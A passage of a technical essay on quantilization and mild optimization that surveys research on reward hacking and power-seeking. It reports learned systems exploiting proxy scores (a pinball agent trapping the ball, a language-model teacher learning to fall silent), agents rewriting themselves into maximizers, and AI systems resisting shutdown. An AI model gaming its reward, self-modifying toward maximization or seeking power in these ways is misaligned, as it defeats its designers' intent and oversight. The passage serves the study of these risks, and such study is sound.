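Taylor illustrated the problem in 2015 with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. γ picks each number uniformly at random. A system that quantilizes each game separately at 12.5% picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1. Under γ, only one pair in 64 has both numbers in that range. If those pairs cause all the harm, the system does 64 times as much expected harm as γ.

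The system could instead rank pairs by their total score and draw from the top 12.5%, those totaling at least 1.5. Only an eighth of these are harmful, so the expected harm is 8 times that of γ. The average total score falls from 1.875 to about 1.67.

The difference is much larger for the shop over ten seasons. Suppose ten plans drawn from γ have an average total hidden cost of at most 10 points, and that plans can combine to do harm in any way.

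| How the system picks ten plans | Expected total score | Cost multiplier | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies γ each season | 61.7 | 1 | 51.7 |
| Draws from the top 59% of ten-plan sequences | 76.5 | 1.7 | 59.6 |
| Draws from the top 10% of ten-plan sequences | 106.8 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Draws from the top 79% of plans each season | 77.7 | 10 | −22.3 |
| Draws from the top 10% of plans each season | 217 | 10 billion | About −100 billion |

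Taylor's theorem applies to whole sequences as well as to single plans, so 59.6 is the best guarantee available. A system that quantilizes each season separately cannot do better than copying γ. Raising one season's multiplier by a small amount x adds at most 6.17x points to the expected score and at least 10x to the worst expected hidden cost.

Quantilizing whole sequences has practical drawbacks. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten plans, and the system has to keep to the one it draws even if circumstances change. It could instead draw a strategy for responding to events, but there are even more possible strategies than sequences. If it redrew each season from the top 10% of the remaining sequences, the multiplier would compound again.

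### When harms add up

The multiplier doesn't compound if the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each season. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is then at most ten times that of γ in each season, and therefore also in total. With a budget of 1 per season, it guarantees 117 points over ten seasons.

Taylor gave an example in which the assumption that harms add up fails badly. Suppose an AI system trades one share every minute, and γ gives buying and selling equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the file is the code of a hostile AI, the computer starts that AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so the assumption implies that the system does at most twice the harm of random trading. But a system that deliberately produced the hostile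 AI's code would make that sequence of trades 2^1,000,000 times as likely as random trading would.

Taylor didn't expect a system that quantilizes each trade independently to produce such a file. The example shows only that a cap on each decision can't rule one out when something coordinates the decisions. Taylor asked whether some condition on costs would allow independent quantilization while ruling out the hostile program, but left the question open.

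If each harm depends on at most m decisions, independent 0.1-quantilization multiplies the expected harm by at most 10^m, however many decisions there are in total. For example, if a supplier drops the shop after two particular plans in successive seasons, m is 2 and the factor is at most 100. To rely on this bound, the designers would still have to know that no harm depends on more than m decisions.

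Another approach is to make coordination less likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that general limits on optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes an alternative in which systems are trained without any reward for results beyond a limited time, which removes the incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes. It cites a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, avoided multi-step cheating by language-model agents. A short horizon reduces the incentive to combine steps harmfully, but steps can still combine harmfully by accident.

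### How the older theories separate the steps

Robust decision theory has a similar difficulty with time. Operations researchers often model repeated choices as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for planning when those probabilities are uncertain. With a discount factor λ for future rewards, the value of a state s is

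V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + λ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P V(next state)].

The planner can solve the problem one step at a time because the opponent picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This property of the ambiguity set is called rectangularity. Without it, the opponent's choice in one state can restrict its choices elsewhere, and the planner may have to consider the whole future at once.

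Rectangularity can make the planner too cautious. Suppose someone draws two balls from an urn that is between 40% and 60% black, putting the first ball back before drawing the second. They win $100 if the first ball is black and another $100 if the second is red. If the urn stays the same, the expected winnings are $100 whatever the share of black balls. A rectangular set also allows the urn to be 40% black for the first draw and 60% black for the second, which reduces the worst-case expectation to $80.

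In economics, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) connected rectangularity with dynamic consistency, meaning that people still want to follow their plans when new information arrives. Another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, shows how dynamic consistency can fail. A bet that pays on black or yellow has a two-thirds chance of winning, while one that pays on red or yellow might have only a one-third chance, so a cautious person prefers the first. But if the person then learns that the ball isn't yellow, they prefer the second, because red has at least a one-third chance and black might have none.

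Epstein and Schneider showed that people who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and update every prior in their set, avoid such reversals if the set is rectangular. For this urn, the set has to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. The worst case for a bet on black or yellow is then an urn with no yellow or black balls, which is impossible here. The person therefore prefers to bet on red or yellow from the start, which is consistent but gives up a known two-thirds chance of winning.

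Like rectangularity, Taylor's assumption that costs add up across steps lets a planner treat each step separately. However, it takes options away from the opponent, so the guarantee may be false. Rectangularity gives the opponent extra options, so its guarantee holds but may be too low.

### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and called the result quantilal control. A reference policy σ, which might describe how a person would do the job, replaces the base distribution. Each state has an unknown, non-negative penalty, and the average penalty under σ is at most k.

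Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. By the same argument as in the one-shot case,

guaranteed value = expected reward − k × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

Suppose the reference policy is a human driver who spends 1% of the time on private roads. A delivery system that spends 30% of its time there has a cost multiplier of at least 30. The multiplier doesn't compound with the length of the journey, because it compares total shares of time. Entering a state that the reference policy never visits carries an unlimited penalty, so the best policy never enters it.

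A system can't divide its time among states however it likes. A van, for example, can't always be at a customer's door, because it has to drive between customers. The best policy therefore usually isn't a top slice of anything. But if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before, some best policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomize. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting.

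The best policy depends on the starting state, unlike in ordinary maximization. A system that recalculates partway through, as if it were starting again, may therefore change its plan and lose the original guarantee.

Quantilal control also assumes that harms add up, here over the states visited. The trading example would meet this condition if each state included the full record of past trades, and the multiplier would then account for the hostile program correctly. But a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states would still take too long.

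### An agent that draws only once

The threshold agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* avoids compounding in the simplest case, because it makes one random draw and stays in the state it picks. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, a share e of states have corrupt rewards, and at least a share 1 − δ of states have an observed reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all the corrupt states are among those the agent might pick, and are really worth nothing. The average true reward is then at least

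δ × (1 − e/(1 − δ)).

If a fraction e of states is corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √e, which guarantees an average of (1 − √e)². When e is 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.97 and the guaranteed average is about 0.94.

An agent often can't get much reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose a policy instead. Drawing at random from the highest-scoring policies may not help, because they can all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The paper's general agent therefore considers policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, and favours those with larger sets. This gives a weaker guarantee and takes too much computation for practical use.

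The simple quantilizing agent had mixed results in a simulated grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square appeared to give a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and up to four goal squares were worth 0.9 each. With four goals, a standard learning agent spent most of its time on the corrupt square and averaged a true reward of 0.009. The quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77, but individual runs varied widely because an agent that picks the corrupt square stays there.

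With one goal, the simulated agent averaged only 0.05 at the same threshold and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. Both thresholds should allow the same two squares, and choosing evenly between those squares would average 0.45, so the agent can't have been choosing evenly.

### Satisficers and quantilizers that build successors

Some decisions affect which rule an agent uses for later ones. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's in the same position, so the change can't lower the expected score. If rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out a complicated plan, the satisficer may well choose to become a maximizer.

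Commenters correctly objected that a satisficer already on course to meet its target has no reason to change, but one of them also described a game show in which a satisficer does. The contestant, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer to meet her target.

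She is dynamically inconsistent, because before the toss she wants to turn down the 9 that she would later accept. She could fix this by committing to a strategy in advance instead of becoming a maximizer. But another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that can't rewrite itself might still build a separate maximizer.

MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if γ rarely does, but this argument gives less protection over many decisions. If the chance of building one is one in 100,000 at each decision, the chance of building at least one over 70,000 decisions is about 50%.

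A project made of ordinary steps is a more serious problem. Suppose building a maximizer takes ten steps, each with a 10% chance under γ, so γ completes the project once in ten billion attempts. If the next step always scores highest, because it brings the system closer to a very high score, a 0.1-quantilizer takes every step with certainty.

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant raise a different objection, that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is compatible with MIRI's answer, because a system that is unlikely to build a maximizer may also be unlikely to build a quantilizer. Its choice depends on how common each option is under γ and how well it scores. Programmers routinely use maximizing software. If 5% of the programs they might write for a task are maximizers, and these score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer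 picks a maximizer half the time.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. A maximizer that does both has a reason to keep its goal, because a successor with another goal would probably do worse by the current one. But a quantilizer's q and γ are not part of its score, so a successor without them can score just as well or better.

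According to Demski and Garrabrant, existing results on agents that can trust their successors cover only limited kinds of decision rules, such as satisficing with a threshold. In this respect, satisficing has had more theoretical support than quantilizing.

### Passing a target from step to step

The game-show contestant could also avoid the inconsistency by changing her target after the toss. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician, and several colleagues have worked on aspiration-based designs, which take this approach. The agent starts with a target for its expected total and gives itself a new target at each step, chosen so that the targets average out to the original one. *Mild optimization* lists their first post on the subject, by Clément Dumas and Heitzig, under October 2023.

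One way to do this is to work out where the target lies between the lowest and highest totals the agent can expect, and then keep the same relative position at the next step. The contestant can expect between 8.5 and 9 paperclips. A target of 8.75 is halfway between, so if she wins the toss, her new target is 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10. She meets it by tossing another coin to decide whether to accept the 9. If she loses the first toss, she gets 8, so the average over both cases is 8.75.

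With her original target of 9, the new target after a win would be 10. She would turn down the 9 and meet her target without rewriting herself.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) deals with several criteria at once. Its targets resemble Selten's separate aspirations for separate goals, but they apply to averages.

Meeting a target on average does not limit hidden costs. In the shop, a system could reach an expected score of 20 by taking the faulty 100-point plan 20% of the time and a zero-point plan otherwise. If the faulty plan has the entire hidden cost of 1,000, the system's expected true value is −180. Drawing from the top 11.7% of plans also averages 20 points but guarantees an expected true value of at least about 11.5. An aspiration-based agent therefore needs another rule for choosing among the policies that meet its target, and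 staying close to γ is one option.

### Do mild rules still seek power?

An agent might also resist being switched off, or acquire resources, because doing so helps with many different goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that this tendency isn't limited to maximizers.

In a simple example based on the video game Pac-Man, the character can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives in four of these cases and dies in two, because each outcome has the highest score in two cases and the character survives in two of the three outcomes.

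The theorem compares a set of outcomes A, such as dying, with another set B, such as surviving. A decision rule is n-retargetable from A to B if every assignment of scores that makes the rule favour A can be rearranged in n ways that make it favour B, with no rearranged assignment counted twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many assignments then make the rule favour B as make it favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Since staying alive or gaining power usually makes more outcomes available, n can be very large.

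They show that the result applies to satisficers that choose with equal probability among all acceptable outcomes, provided that B contains n copies of A. Roughly, this means that swapping outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B without changing the full set of options. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, the satisficer always survives if dying scores 0 and otherwise has an equal chance of dying or surviving, so no assignment of scores makes it favour dying.

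The result also applies to quantilizers, but only if the base distribution gives every available option the same probability. In the Pac-Man example, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second-best one-third of the time. Like the maximizer, it is more likely to survive in four cases and more likely to die in two.

A uniform base distribution removes most of a quantilizer's intended safety. If power-seeking plans are rare enough under the base distribution γ, the cap keeps them rare whatever their scores, so the quantilizer can't be retargeted to favour them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a quantilizer with a suitable γ to seek power in a single choice. A satisficer lacks this protection unless it draws its options from a similar distribution.

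The theorem also treats every rearrangement of the scores equally, but designers choose scores for particular purposes. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. For example, the results are not a concern if a system's goals match human interests.

Repetition can remove the quantilizer's protection here too, if seeking power takes a series of steps that are each common under γ.

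## Tests on learned systems

In practice, γ and the proxy score usually come from trained neural networks, and the system only approximates the rule its designers chose. The proofs don't cover the resulting errors, so experiments are needed to find out whether quantilizing still helps.

### Three games with misleading scores

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy score that a maximizer could exploit.

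| Game | Intended goal | Proxy score | Human recordings | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish line quickly | How far right the car is | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot hopping forward | How far the robot leans forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | The game's own points | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

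To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to copy them. Another network copied all the recordings, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy score.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true score in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so copying people was enough to avoid the maximizer's failures in those two games.

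Video Pinball was the only game in which quantilizers had a guarantee, so it should have suited them best. Carey points out that the networks learned from a limited sample of play and copied it imperfectly. With q = 0.01, the top slice has about 38 recordings in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball. The Video Pinball networks' proxy scores also didn't clearly rise as q fell, whereas an exact quantilizer's average proxy score can't fall as q gets smaller. The Video Pinball result seems to reflect the difficulty of copying pinball players more than any fault in quantilization.

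Even the successful Hopper network wasn't strictly a quantilizer, because it predicted the probabilities of different movements at each joint and then used the average movement. If half the players pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the network would hold it still. The cap on the cost multiplier doesn't apply to that movement, since none of the players made it.

### Best-of-n in language models

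A language model's ordinary responses to a prompt can serve as the base distribution γ. The proxy score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a response. In best-of-n, a larger n raises the cap on the cost multiplier, much as a smaller q does.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied what happens as n grows. Pythia, a small language model, generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Since people can't rate millions of responses, a larger reward model stood in for the true score. Smaller reward models trained on its preferences, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong, provided the proxy score. In several runs, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

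Best-of-n can start to get worse at a small n. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that it got worse beyond n = 16 when 25% of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which real raters disagree. In the shop, average true value also peaks early, at n = 5, if the faulty plan carries the entire hidden cost.

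Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average true score has at most one turning point as n increases. Their theorem allows the true score to keep rising, although they call reward hacking "inevitable". If the score does peak, designers can use the paper's algorithm to search for the best n. The algorithm needs true scores for a sample of responses, which could come from a more expensive reward model. Designers could also use those scores to estimate Taylor's budget k, with the usual risk of missing rare harms.

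In a more artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between the proxy and true scores among the top 5%. They then compared best-of-n with a softer version that also draws n responses but picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. Once n reached about 50, the softer version's true score was about 10% higher.

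A quantilizer would need a fairly large q in this test. With q at 0.05 or below, it would draw only from the responses that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, while with q = 0.2, a quarter of its draws would come from that group.

### Caps compared with penalties

None of these language-model experiments tests a q-quantilizer directly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* comes closest, comparing best-of-n with a rule that has a chi-squared penalty. Its cost assumption is a limit on the reward model's average squared error under the base model. The penalized rule has the same form as the shop's best rule under a root-mean-square budget, and the system implements it by rejection sampling.

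In theory, the penalized rule does better than best-of-n. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.001 and the base model produces good responses reasonably often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalized rule falls short of a good policy by about 0.001, while best-of-n may fall short by 0.01 even with the best choice of n. But best-of-n does nearly as well if the good policy has a modest cost multiplier.

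The experiments used questions in mathematics and other subjects, with responses that are either right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, an ideal policy can draw from its correct answers in proportion to γ, which makes each of them 50 times as likely. That policy is a 0.02-quantilizer of the true score, which explains why a cap might work well on such questions, as the paper suggests for best-of-n.

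With Phi-3-Mini and the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the penalized rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the penalized rule raised it by 12.4%. The penalized rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of test and reward model, but many of the differences could have been due to chance.

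The comparison also favoured the penalized rule, because the experimenters chose the best penalty strength for each case but kept n at 8,192. This cap lets a response become up to 8,192 times as likely, so it hardly restrains the system. A fairer test would also tune n or q for each case.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare chi-squared and KL penalties in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the proxy and true scores are correlated under a base policy, and prove that a chi-squared penalty then gives a lower bound on the change in true score. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

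This assumption excludes the shop's worst case. If the faulty plan has a hidden cost of 1,000, proxy score and true value are negatively correlated across the list, so recorded sales wouldn't count as a proxy. If the hidden cost is 100, the correlation is about 0.91. Requiring a correlation therefore places some limit on how concentrated the harm can be, which the average budget doesn't.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. The table shows the median true score over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

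| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on time spent | Chi-squared on time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | Same as on actions | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

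The last two columns measure how much time the system spends in each state and what it does there. Kosoy's quantilal control also measures time spent in each state. This matters a great deal for glucose control, where the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A system that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Limiting the time spent in each state guards against this because it accounts for effects that build up over many steps.

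The choice between KL and chi-squared generally made less difference. For the language model, the gap of 0.13 points was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured time in states, ignoring actions, KL did better than chi-squared on pandemic policy. They mention quantilizers as an alternative but didn't test a hard cap on the ratio of time spent, so it's unclear how Kosoy's version would compare.

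*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the correlation assumption and applies robust optimization to proxy scores that satisfy it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the reward estimates pessimistic instead of limiting distance from the base model. This pessimism resembles Gillen's idea of ranking actions by a lower bound on their value.

A KL penalty also becomes much safer if the system uses ranks instead of raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues propose drawing a random number of responses, with an average of μ + 1, and taking the best. They show that this method nearly matches the KL rule when the scores are percentile ranks. Its cost multiplier is at most the average number of draws, μ + 1. With an average of ten draws, the shop's system would take the faulty plan at most 1% of the time, compared with about 90% for the KL rule with raw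 scores and λ = 10. Much of the KL rule's trouble in the shop therefore comes from relying on how large an inflated score is.

### Satisficing with a reward model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes inspiration from Simon's 1956 paper. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. A KL penalty keeps the model near its usual behaviour.

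To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers sorted responses from the model Zephyr-7B by harmlessness score, which ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The method then used this kind of threshold on a set of safety prompts. It met the harmlessness target and beat an earlier method, which maximizes a weighted mixture of rewards, by 22.3% on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings.

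The method satisfices only on the secondary goals. The system still maximizes helpfulness, so it still favors responses that the helpfulness score wrongly rates highly. The method makes no assumption about hidden cost, and its thresholds protect only against harms that some reward model measures, just as the shop owner's separate goal covers only cancelled orders. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether the method reduces over-optimization of a flawed score.

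The method also chooses each token, a word or part of a word, separately. Its limit on KL divergence for the whole response grows with the number of tokens, so a long response can drift further from the base model than a short one.

### A safe person and an imitation of one

The base model may be unsafe. In one example from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, both the base model and a version trained to be helpful gave unsafe responses to a question about disposing of a body. Many of the other tests measured correct answers or predicted ratings, so they give little evidence about the safety of their base models.

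A model might do something harmful even if the people it imitates never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, where it is uncertain what a person would do, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent optimizing a score can seek out those actions. Suppose the shop's staff would never choose the faulty plan, but a model of the staff gives it a 1% chance. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses the model as γ could then choose the plan every time.

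Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. The imitator must assign some probability to people behaving as usual until an unprecedented event, then switching to maximizing the agent's score. This probability is meaningful if the event and the goal are simple to describe. The agent can then wait for the event and start maximizing its score with only a small increase in KL divergence. More training data helps only very slowly, because there are still simple events that have never happened.

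In a practical test, experimenters trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The teacher's reward depended on how positive those replies sounded. Instead of a penalty, the experimenters set a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

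The teacher learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the reward model gave the empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher fell silent. After that, the base model also assigned silence a high probability, so continuing added very little divergence. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat version's about 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

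A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who stays silent like this. If they are right, the trained system was further from real people than from the model imitating them.

These budgets are loose by the standards of quantilization. A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), which is about 2.3 nats for q = 0.1, and a divergence of 10 nats would require q to be about 0.00005. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 0.1-quantilizer would fail in the same way, but it does show why the limit should apply to the whole conversation, since a small allowance for each token can permit a large change at the beginning.

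Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible models of the trusted person. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. In the shop, if one plausible model gives the faulty plan a 2% chance and another gives it none, the cautious model gives it none.

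If the correct model is among those it considers, the cautious model never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a limit on KL divergence from the cautious model is also a limit on KL divergence from the person. The same reasoning works for a quantilizer's cap, because 1/q times the cautious model's probability can't exceed 1/q times the person's. If the cautious model's probabilities add up to less than q, the quantilizer's capped probabilities can't add up to 1, so it has to ask for help some of the time.

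Requests for help become rare in the long run, but nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious model efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues had no experimental results for it. They also wrote in 2024 that AI systems were too weak to show the full failure their theory predicts. Language models have become much more capable since, so the small models in these tests may understate the problem.

A simpler adjustment is to change how varied the base model's responses are. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adds a temperature setting for the base model to methods that select by reward. If a lower temperature squares every probability before rescaling, a response that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes a million times less likely. A lower temperature could suppress rare harmful responses, but it also suppresses rare good ones, and it doesn't help if the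 model's most common response is harmful.

### The cost of sampling

A quantilizer needs about 1/q draws for each choice, so a 0.001-quantilizer that pays a dollar a draw would spend about $1,000 per choice. This is affordable for a short answer, but not for every step of a long project. Quantilizing whole projects avoids compounding, but then each draw has to be a complete project.

A system that doesn't know the cutoff score can draw a larger batch, such as 100 of the shop's plans, and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random. A given plan a appears 100 × γ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The cost multiplier is therefore at most 10, even though the system draws 100 plans. The expected score is about 20.5. The guaranteed value is about 10.5, compared with 11.7 for the exact quantilizer and 8.2 for best-of-10. This method takes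 ten times as many draws as best-of-10.

The penalized rules also require repeated sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that the chi-squared rule needs a number of draws roughly proportional to R/β, where R is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Rejection sampling for the KL rule can require about e^(R/β) draws, or about 22,000 when R/β is 10. Training a model to produce the desired distribution directly would avoid the repeated sampling, but the trained model may not copy the distribution accurately, as Carey found.

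### Training against costs nobody can see

The hidden cost is, by definition, missing from the score, so designers can't train a system to reduce it in the usual way. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by using a task with known answers or treating a larger reward model as the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their language model on the "true" score, because they found that a system could exploit that score too.

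*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes a ceiling on the proxy's error, which can rise with distance from the base model, and uses it to limit how far the score can overestimate. Taylor's k times the cost multiplier is such a ceiling. The assumption helps only if the ceiling is low enough to be informative at the distances the system can reach. *Whether or Where?* (2026) offers a way to check the highest-scoring responses before a system goes into use, but it requires an independent source of correct answers.

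Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a way to train a quantilizer without knowing the true cost function. Taylor's rule guards against every non-negative cost function, and in general there seems to be no practical way to find the best policy against all of them. Christiano proposed guarding only against cost functions that a computer can learn and calculate efficiently. One network would choose actions, and another would search for the cost function that makes those actions look worst compared with draws from γ. Designers could train both networks at once, with each adapting to the other.

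Laidlaw and colleagues did something similar in their experiments. They alternated between training a network to tell the system's behaviour from the base policy's and training the system to score highly while staying hard to tell apart from the base policy. However, their method estimates a chi-squared or KL penalty rather than the quantilizer's cap.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to have a second system bet on whether an action came from the AI or from γ. Suppose half the actions come from each, and a bet on the AI wins one point if it's right and loses ten if it's wrong. Betting on the AI for a given action is profitable on average only if the AI takes that action more than ten times as often as γ does. Training the AI to leave no profitable bets would therefore enforce the cap of a 0.1-quantilizer, without anyone specifying a cost.

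Both methods are limited by what the second network can learn. Suppose the shop's plans fall into ten product categories of 100 plans each, and the network can tell the categories apart but not the plans within them. If the average cost must be 1 point per plan, the worst cost function the network can find puts 10 points on every plan in one category. A system that always took the faulty plan would seem to guarantee 90 points, but its real worst case is −900. Restricting the opponent to learnable costs may therefore leave out some of the rare harms that quantilizers are meant to limit.
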